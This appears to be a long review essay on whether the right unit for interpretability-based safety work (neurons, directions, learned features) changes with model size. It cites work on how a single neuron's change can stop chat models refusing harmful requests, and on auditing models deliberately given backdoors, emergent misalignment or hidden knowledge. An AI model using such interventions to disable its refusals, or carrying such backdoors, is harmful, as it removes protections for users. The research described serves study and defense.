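# Does the right unit of analysis for model safety change with model scale?

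## The parts of a model and what makes one the right unit

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Those who work on safety look for the parts of a large language model that make it refuse a harmful request, or that show when it is deceiving someone. They first have to choose a unit of analysis, meaning the kind of part to look for. The candidates include single neurons, attention heads, whole layers, directions in the model's internal activity, and features that a second network learns to extract from that activity.

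The best unit might depend on model scale, meaning the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). A unit that explains refusal in a model with one billion parameters could be useless in a model with seventy billion. Some researchers hold that single neurons control safety behavior at every size, and others say the same of a few directions. Others expect the relevant structure to spread over more parts as models grow, and some think size matters less than the behavior being studied and the purpose of the study.

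*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that analyses resting on wrong assumptions about a network's basic units "will be doomed", and gives the example of inspecting neurons one at a time in a network that stores its information in combinations of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper, treats any proposed division of a network as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can falsify, which seems right. Inconsistent terminology makes this harder. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a "feature" (a neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, a node in a circuit) and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

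### Inside one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Lux.jl's *Qwen3 Implementation from Scratch*, a tutorial that rebuilds Alibaba's Qwen3 models in code, shows how. The layer rescales a copy of the stream, runs attention on the copy and adds the result back to the stream. It then repeats these steps with the feed-forward block in place of attention. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

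Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query from the current token's stream and compares it with keys from that token and the ones before it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that key's value vector, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. A layer has many heads running in parallel, each matching queries to keys in its own way.

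The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on one token at a time. *QuLoC* (2026), a paper on compressing models of the later Qwen3.5 series, writes the version that Qwen models use in one line:

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the rescaled stream, the three W's are matrices of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into numbers close to zero.

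A neuron is one entry of the list inside the outer brackets. Neuron i's activation is hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x), where gᵢ and uᵢ are its rows of W_gate and W_up. The block then adds hᵢ times a fixed vector, column i of W_down, to the stream. Suppose gᵢ · x = 2 and uᵢ · x = 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3, and if the neuron's fixed vector is (0.1, −0.2, 0), the stream changes by (0.53, −1.06, 0). The activation can also be negative, which reverses the direction of the change.

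*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units that researchers have used, also applies the word "neuron" to any single coordinate of a layer's output. Work on safety usually reserves the word for hidden units of the MLP. One argument for this narrower sense is that the residual stream's individual coordinates have no special standing, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the weights to match, and get the same model. The MLP applies its activation function to each hidden unit separately, so a rotation there would change the computation. That makes single neurons a more natural place to look for meaning than single stream coordinates, though researchers may not find any there.

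### Directions, subspaces and learned features

Neurons, heads and layers come with the architecture. The remaining units are ones that researchers have to find.

A direction is a line in activation space along which some property varies, such as how formal a text is. Researchers represent it by a vector r of length 1 and measure how far the stream x lies along it with

s = r · x

In a toy stream with three coordinates, x = (2, 1, 2), the direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives s = x · r = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A neuron also writes along a direction, its fixed vector, but most directions don't match any single neuron's vector.

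A low-rank subspace is what a few directions span together. If the columns of a matrix U are k directions at right angles to one another, the position of the stream within the subspace is

s = Uᵀx

Adding the second direction (0, 0, 1) to the toy example gives s = (2, 2), which is two numbers instead of three. The reduction is larger in a real model, where k might be 5 and the stream has thousands of coordinates. The same idea applies to weight changes. A rank-1 change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers to write down, while an arbitrary change takes almost 16.8 million.

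Mueller and colleagues distinguish subspaces that consist of a chosen group of neurons from those that mix neurons in arbitrary proportions. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ possible groups, too many to try one by one, and there are infinitely many possible mixtures. Researchers therefore need extra tools, such as a trained classifier, to find them.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most popular machinery of this kind. An SAE is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

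x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with most of the f's equal to zero

Each dⱼ is a learned direction, or SAE feature, and fⱼ is how active it is. The full formula also has a constant term. The dictionary can hold more directions than the stream has coordinates, which matters if models store more concepts than they have neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. In the toy example, a dictionary of five directions might include (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the SAE activates only those two, each at strength 2, it reconstructs x as (1.2, 1.6, 2), with an error of (0.8, −0.6, 0).

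That missing part matters in practice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites an experiment that replaced the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The paper also cites a finding that SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one. So an SAE's features depend on its training data as well as on the model, and a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

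### How many units a model has

Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, an online catalog of single-neuron experiments, covers all 442,368 neurons in one mid-sized open model, which has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, also lists a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 32 attention heads per layer in the model's configuration file. Groups of four heads share one set of keys and values, so each layer has eight sets. The model has 8.2 billion parameters, of which Qwen counts 6.95 billion outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 5.4 billion of those are in the feed-forward blocks, based on the formula in *QuLoC*, which counts three weight matrices per block.

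Qwen3-32B has the same basic design and about four times the parameters. Its counts, from Lux.jl's tutorial, grow at very different rates.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 64 | 1.8× |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 5,120 | 1.25× |
| Attention heads, all layers | 1,152 | 4,096 | 3.6× |
| Neurons, all layers | 442,368 | 1,638,400 | 3.7× |

The number of neurons and heads grows almost as fast as the number of parameters, while the residual stream they all write into hardly widens. This affects what "a few units" means. If ten neurons control some behavior in the 8B model and 37 control it in the 32B model, the number has risen but the share has stayed the same. A paper that reports counts could describe this as the behavior spreading out, while one that reports percentages could describe it as no change. The ambiguity is much smaller for directions,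 because the stream has 4,096 independent directions in the 8B model and 5,120 in the 32B model.

Across developers, the number of neurons is not even roughly proportional to the number of parameters. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The smallest, Mistral-Small, has 32,768 neurons per layer, while the largest, Mistral-Large, has 28,672. Mistral-Large has five times as many parameters as Mistral-Small but not quite twice as many neurons in total.

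### Probing, steering and ablation

Researchers test a candidate unit in three main ways, and the results license different conclusions.

Probing tests whether a model's activations contain particular information. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without some property, such as deceptive and honest answers, and train a simple classifier, the probe, to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain something correlated with the property, but the model may not use it. The probe may also detect a different property, such as rudeness, if the deceptive answers in the training examples are also rude. Mueller and colleagues raise both problems with the probing work of the late 2010s, which often lacked consistent baselines and causal checks. They say these problems pushed the field toward experiments that intervene on the model.

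Steering is one such intervention. Researchers add a vector to the activations, or raise or lower a unit, and watch what the model does. The Neuron Persona Library pushed every neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Each push added a vector along the neuron's output direction, with a length between half and one and a quarter times that of a typical residual stream. The result therefore shows what that direction can do when it is comparable in strength to the rest of the residual stream, but not whether the neuron has a similar effect in ordinary use. The Neuron Persona Library also cautions that it used a single question, that another AI model labeled the replies, and that under strong pushes about a third of replies change when the same runs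 are batched differently.

Ablation takes a unit's contribution away and measures what the model loses. Mueller and colleagues express the result as an indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

In this formula, m is the quantity of interest, x the input, z the unit, z₁ its natural value and z₂ the value the experimenter imposes. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.95 in a normal run and 0.15 with the unit replaced, the indirect effect is 0.80. Researchers "remove" a unit by setting z₂ to zero, to the unit's average over many inputs, or to its value on a contrasting input, and the choice can affect the result. If a neuron's value is always near 3, for example, zero is an abnormal setting, and the damage that follows may come from that abnormality.

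These interventions bear on two claims that papers often conflate. A unit is sufficient for a behavior if activating it alone causes the behavior, and necessary if the behavior disappears without it. David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, which Mueller and colleagues take as their starting point, requires that the effect occur with the cause and not without it. In real networks, a unit can meet one condition but not the other. If two heads can each trigger refusal independently, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. An experimenter who removes them one at a time would see no effect and might wrongly dismiss both. A larger model has more parts that could serve as backups, so single-unit ablations deserve more suspicion there, whether or not the backups turn out to exist.

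The wording of some papers makes this harder to follow. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) uses "sufficient" to mean that changing one neuron is enough to stop a model refusing. In the terms above, that is closer to a claim that the neuron is needed for refusal. The two claims still differ, because the intervention can force the neuron to a value far outside its normal range, which can disrupt a mechanism even if the mechanism doesn't depend on that neuron.

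### Why refusal is the usual test

Most experiments on safety and scale concern refusal, largely because it is easy to study. Developers train chat models to refuse, the outcome is close to yes or no, and researchers can compare the activations for harmful and harmless requests. Different groups can also run the same test using public collections of harmful requests. The usual score is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing (most papers call it the attack success rate).

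Kazemi and colleagues hold out 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, for the final test and score the replies with two automatic judges. A Claude model checks that the reply is coherent and does not refuse, and a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, checks whether the reply is unsafe. They avoid searching for stock refusal phrases because a model can open with an apology and then supply the harmful content anyway, or decline by changing the subject.

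Refusal is still a small part of safety. A model's compliance rate on dangerous requests doesn't show whether it deceives or flatters its users, or whether it refuses innocent questions that contain an alarming word. Refusal may also be unusually easy to localize. The model often decides whether to refuse in the first few words of its reply, and a decision made at one moment could plausibly pass through a bottleneck. Deception can run through a long conversation and depends on what the model represents as true, so there is less reason to expect a bottleneck. Results on refusal could therefore make safety behavior in general look more localized than it is.

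### Five criteria for the right unit

"Right" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about scale arises because researchers use the word differently. Five criteria cover most of the literature.

1. Few units suffice. An explanation in terms of three neurons is more useful than one in terms of forty thousand. The size of the unit has to count as well, or a whole layer would win by default.

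2. People can read the unit, in the sense that they can say what it stands for and check this against the text that activates it. Many neurons do badly here because they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same trouble with attention heads.

3. Changing the unit has few side effects. Researchers usually check this with ability tests such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Kazemi and colleagues found that their basic one-neuron intervention cost models 8.8 percentage points on MMLU on average, while a version that adjusts to each prompt cost 0.6. Both versions act on the same neurons, so the criterion judges the method of intervention along with the unit.

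4. The unit predicts behavior on new inputs. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model that refuses a request does so because of a concept of toxicity or because the request mentions a particular demographic group. Units of either sort could fit the test prompts equally well, and only the concept of toxicity would be likely to hold up elsewhere. Sharkey and colleagues give prediction a place in their definition of understanding a network: knowledge of its mechanisms counts if it lets someone predict the network's behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it, such as finer control.

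5. The unit recurs in other models. On a weak reading, the same kind of unit works when researchers search each model afresh. On a strong reading, a particular unit from one model has a counterpart in the next. Neuron 500 of layer 10 means nothing in a model with a different training run, so the strong reading needs some way of matching units up.

These criteria can disagree. A direction might control a behavior cleanly but be very hard to describe in words, while an SAE feature with an obvious meaning might barely affect the output. Two papers may recommend different units simply because they prioritize different criteria.

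### What else changes when size changes

The effect of scale is easiest to isolate in models that differ only in size, but public models almost always differ in other ways too. Even the Qwen3 family, among the closest approximations, has differences in training. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all of its models learned from the same 36 trillion or so tokens, but the later training, which shapes how a model behaves in conversation, differs by size. Qwen3-32B and the 235-billion-parameter flagship went through four stages: worked examples of long reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, a stage that merges the model's reasoning mode (in which it writes out a chain of thought before answering) with its direct-answer mode, and general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. The models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters instead learned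 to imitate the outputs of the two large ones, a process called distillation.

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B differ in both size and training method, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of size. If refusal turned out to occupy more neurons in the 32B model, that might be because of its size or because the 8B model learned refusal through distillation. The five distilled models allow a cleaner comparison and span a factor of 23 in parameters, but the largest has 14 billion, below the range where many of the claims about scale apply.

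The shape of the network also changes with scale. Qwen's 0.6B and 1.7B models have the same number of layers and heads, but the widths are doubled in the larger model. The 14B and 32B models both have a residual stream of width 5,120, but the number of layers rises from 40 to 64. A trend across the family therefore mixes the effects of width and depth. In mixture-of-experts models, "size" is also ambiguous. Qwen's flagship has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for any one token, because each layer has 128 alternative feed-forward blocks and sends each token through eight of them.

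Comparisons across generations and developers are harder to interpret because the models also differ in training data. The Qwen team trained Qwen3 on twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5 and reports that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model performs about as well as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 one. If the organization of safety behavior depends on what a model can do, these two models belong together, but a graph against parameter count would separate them. Reasoning mode also complicates comparisons because the same Qwen3 model can run with it on or off. Kazemi and colleagues switched it off for all their Qwen3 tests, so their findings about single neurons apply to models that answer without first writing out a chain of thought.

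## The case for single neurons at every size

Neurons have a practical advantage over directions and learned features because every model already has them. Nobody needs to train a second network to find them, and a researcher can read one the same way in a model with one billion parameters as in one with a trillion. If single neurons also did recognizable jobs at every size, they would be the obvious unit for safety work. By 2023 most interpretability researchers had stopped believing that they did, but in 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on the idea too early.

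### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Some neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. The most famous example, in Google's image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation for them was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

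Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer for general readers, shows how two neurons could represent five concepts. "Dog" is neuron A at 0.5 and neuron B at 0, "apple" is A at 1 and B at 0.5, and so on around a pentagon. Neuron A alone reveals little, because several concepts activate it. The concepts also interfere with one another. If five directions are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbors are 72 degrees apart, so a readout for one concept picks up cos 72°, or about 0.31, of each neighbor. This can be tolerable if the concepts rarely occur together. When "dog" and "heart" do occur together, the two neurons may show "apple". Interference is lower in high dimensions, which have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions.

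The hypothesis doesn't predict whether neurons become more or less crowded as models grow. A larger model has more neurons, which should reduce crowding, but it also learns more concepts, and either number could grow faster.

Neurons scored poorly on interpretability in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's interpretability team rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Tools improved soon afterward. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of every neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, similar in quality to a human expert's on automated metrics. The low scores of 2023 may therefore reflect the tools and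 models of that time as much as the neurons themselves.

### One car neuron or many

Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, has since changed his mind. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his essay from the interpretability company Goodfire (October 2026), argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. He returned to InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been readable. He blames faults in the architecture that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the result look worse. With the same model size and training data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size.

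Cammarata's example of a car neuron shows how a network can have fewer neurons and still be readable. He reports that small networks have coarser concepts, so a network with only one neuron for cars would use it for many kinds of car. If superposition were the rule, that neuron would tend to combine cars with something unrelated, such as cats, because the two seldom interfere. In a larger network, the general car neuron differentiates into many neurons for specific cars. A researcher could study neurons in both networks, but would find "car" in the small one and perhaps "taxi", "van" and "sports car" in the large one.

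If safety concepts follow the same pattern as cars, a neuron for dangerous requests in a small model might correspond to separate neurons for weapons, poisons and fraud in a large one. Neurons would still be the right kind of unit, but a particular neuron would have no single counterpart in the larger model. More neurons would be involved in refusal, though refusal would be no harder to interpret.

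Cammarata also reexamined a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which first gave researchers the idea of superposition. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination. Cammarata now says that nothing recovers it, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things as it develops. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to "do it yourself", where those letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

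Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher formerly at Apollo Research, likes this last idea but still thinks superposition is more likely real than not. He points out that many of the essay's experiments compress a network drastically, for instance by retraining a layer with only ten neurons. Superposition only works well with large numbers of neurons, so he wouldn't have expected to see it there. This is a good objection to the ten-neuron tests but a weaker one to the results from retrained models spanning a 300-fold range. However, InceptionV1 has only about 7 million parameters, around a thousandth as many as Qwen3-8B, so evidence from language models matters more for the question of scale.

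### The 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately and calls each a pole. In the gated blocks that Qwen models use, a strong activation takes its sign from u · x, where g and u are again the neuron's rows of W_gate and W_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, derive the inputs that produce the strongest activations of each sign. These inputs lie in the direction u + g for positive activations and on the line along u − g for negative ones. The two are approximately at right angles, so the structure of the block allows a neuron to have two separate jobs even when there is no shortage of neurons.

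In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2 to 4%. The model has about 3.3 million poles, two for each of its 1,638,400 neurons, so if the audits are representative, between 65,000 and 130,000 poles remain unexplained. If that percentage stayed constant, a larger model would have more unexplained poles, and the poles that matter for safety may not be among the 90%.

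The estimate depends heavily on how far into the weak activations a rater looks. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A rater who looks only at the strongest activations would count one job, while a rater who looks further might count two or three. Some apparent extra jobs came from a tool that used only the text before a token, and so didn't show that the neuron was predicting "boat" as the next word. In smaller samples he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of strong activations are not arbitrary mixtures. He also says he doesn't consider a single score very important, and kept one because early readers felt lost without it.

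Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the effect of the threshold in Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models, by testing how well a judge could tell which texts activate a given unit. On the strongest activations, the judge did about as well with neurons as with features from a transcoder, a second network that imitates a feed-forward block using a few active features at a time. On samples from the full range of activations, the judge did noticeably worse with neurons. So a claim that neurons are readable is a claim about their strongest activations, and it needs a further argument that the weaker ones don't matter much.

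Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and for both dense and mixture-of-experts designs. He leaves the details to a companion paper. The November paper that Goodfire presents as the essay's companion studies a 35-billion-parameter model, so his claim about the largest models has the least supporting detail of any part of his case.

### Circuits built from neurons

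Even perfectly readable neurons would be a poor unit of analysis if explaining one behavior took a hundred thousand of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many are needed. They looked in Llama 3.1 8B for circuits (small sets of units that together produce a behavior) that handle subject-verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", so they measured the difference m between its scores for the two verbs. They used four sentence templates, each with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs.

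To evaluate a circuit C, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with all the units set to their averages. If the intact model favors the correct verb by 4 points, the fully ablated model by 0 and the circuit alone by 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else. A good circuit leaves almost none of the preference behind when it is gone.

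They chose the units with RelP, a method that multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence by an estimate of how strongly m depends on that neuron. RelP gets the estimate by treating the model as linear around the particular input, which takes one backward pass through the network. Integrated gradients, an older method, took ten backward passes in the same experiments and gave noisier results.

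About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, which made circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly by treating the coordinates of the block's output, rather than its hidden units, as the neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, which fits the argument that output coordinates have no special standing. Neurons are also parts of the original model, so using them avoids the reconstruction error of SAEs.

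The same researchers replicated a case study on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. Tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters supported the main result. This is strong evidence that neurons can be an efficient unit for well-defined tasks in small models. It is unclear whether 200 neurons would still be enough in a model with 70 billion parameters, and grammar is probably more mechanical than deciding whether a request is harmful.

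### How many neurons a model needs at once

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each pass, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Claims that neurons are readable need this further evidence, because it matters less that weak activations are hard to interpret if they have little effect.

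Tigges and colleagues then traced which neurons drive a given neuron and which use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model given the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a removed neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

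The 95% figure is the least impressive of these because text that activates a neuron is easy to distinguish from random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, even the vague description "American places" would rule out most random passages. The 73% figure is better evidence because the description has to predict how active the neuron is at each token, although the test covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

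All of this comes from one model, so it can't show what happens with scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the strongest activations and looked for the smallest share that held the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, that share fell with size, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, while the number of neurons rose.

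| Dense family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

For a person trying to understand what a model did on one token, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total, and 286,000 is far too many to read. The measure may overstate the growth somewhat. Larger models have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase for them, which makes the test stricter. The measure also covers everything the model needs to predict ordinary text, so a single behavior could still depend on a few hundred neurons, as subject-verb agreement did in Llama 3.1 8B.

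inneratom-ai also question how sparse the Goodfire model is. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, the shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons too, the same rule kept about 18% of active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brought this down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the component that decides which experts process a token. A neuron can look like a specialist because the router only sends it a narrow range of text. inneratom-ai have not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

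### Whether trained features rediscover neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied the question of scale by looking at what transcoders learn. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if it reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 for both directions. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, neuron features made up about half of the features active at any time, but they were much rarer in early layers.

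Across four Gemma models from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of late-layer dictionary entries that matched neurons rose from 5.9% to 8.9%, 15.6% and then 37.1%. These entries' share of all late-layer activations rose from 57.9% to 82.8%. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rising share of the dictionary to its fixed size, because larger models have more neurons to copy into the same number of entries. The results show that neurons remain prominent up to 27 billion parameters, but not that they become cleaner.

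With a small trained correction, the strongest neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, though they reconstructed the block's output less accurately. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behavior. But transcoders were far better at detecting very specific concepts. For 75.6% of a set of two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in the text that activated it most. The figure for neurons was close to zero, although it was 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons. Transcoders are therefore the better choice for detecting a particular phrase, but there is good reason to start with neurons when tracing how the model arrives at an answer.

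They also argue that neuron features are the ones that recur when researchers retrain a transcoder from a different random start. Their counts support this only for small dictionaries. With 32,000 entries, about 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features matched neurons. With a million entries, only 10,500 of 22,000 did, so separate training runs must also be finding something stable other than neurons.

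### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most attempts to interpret neurons start from the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead ask what a neuron contributes to the output. They did the work in an Anthropic fellowship program. They use the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point.

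One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic from its inputs but has a single, simple effect on the output. It is active on prompts about two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. The automated description from Choi and colleagues doesn't mention the name these topics share.

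In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This addresses the worry that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare.

A low rate of mixed outputs is a weaker result than a low rate of polysemanticity in the old sense. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector, so its output is automatically somewhat consistent. The finding is that these vectors usually express one concept at a time. A safety researcher who wants to monitor a model also needs to know when the neuron will become active, which the finding doesn't establish.

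For facts, Shone and Dunlap partly concede the objection. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could still see how the model recalled the fact, but only by reading them as a group. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) goes further and searches for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviors. It builds on earlier work in which the same neurons served several tasks. On this version of the view, researchers still write explanations in terms of neurons, but each explanation covers many of them.

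### Detecting, steering and auditing with neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons for safety tasks. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. This required no labeled examples or additional training, both of which probes usually need.

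The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons are still a sensible choice when labels are scarce, for example when someone is looking for a new kind of misuse. A developer with thousands of labeled examples would do better to train a classifier. Neurons did relatively better at steering, where adding their output vectors changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

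The auditing experiments are closer to the problems that worry safety researchers. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately given hidden faults: backdoors, which cause bad behavior when a trigger appears; emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehavior; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behavior. They report that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had, which would explain why old labels stay useful.

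The researchers also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and analyzing neurons helped show how. Testing only the models' answers could have missed this. The finding is some of the best evidence that safety researchers can learn something new from studying neurons, but it comes from open-weight models and doesn't establish how the advantage changes with model size.

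### Rare behavior and the limits of readable parts

Much of the other evidence concerns average behavior on ordinary text, and safety failures are rare. Suppose that one token in a thousand involves a decision about a harmful request, and that removing weak activations raises the loss on those tokens from 2 to 6. The average loss would rise by 0.2%, from 2 to 2.004, well within the 2.9% that Tigges and colleagues observed. Their result therefore can't rule out that weak activations matter a great deal for refusal.

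The blogger testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the original reasons for interpretability research was to anticipate problems nobody has seen yet, including in future models. But researchers describe neurons using whatever text they happened to collect. A neuron that looks like a simple detector of legal language might do something else in a situation missing from that text, and unusual situations are the ones safety researchers most want to predict.

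More fundamentally, Heimersheim sees no way for a language model to do all its computations if every neuron has only one meaning, because models seem to do more independent computations than they have neurons, counting each fact they can look up. He expects the computations to be distributed across neurons, so knowing what each neuron responds to wouldn't explain what they compute together. He wrote this before Goodfire's technical paper came out and said the paper might change his mind. Its results on weak activations address part of his worry about incomplete descriptions, but they don't explain how a model can do more computations than it has neurons.

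He is more optimistic about scale itself. He argues that methods that depend on a mathematical property of networks probably won't fail suddenly at the next size, since nothing obvious connects a model's learning stranger concepts to a change in its mathematical structure. He expects methods that get harder with complexity, such as tracing full circuits, to decline gradually instead. If he is right, a researcher could keep reading individual neurons as models grow and still find it harder to explain a whole behavior with them.

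## The case for a few directions at every size

A direction can summarize the work of many neurons. If three thousand neurons each push the residual stream a little toward refusal, a researcher may only need to measure how far the stream has moved along one line, rather than explain each neuron. Some researchers think refusal works like this in chat models of every size. If they are right, the greater number of neurons in larger models matters little, because their combined effect on the stream stays simple.

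### How researchers estimate a direction

Most of this work starts from an estimate called the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

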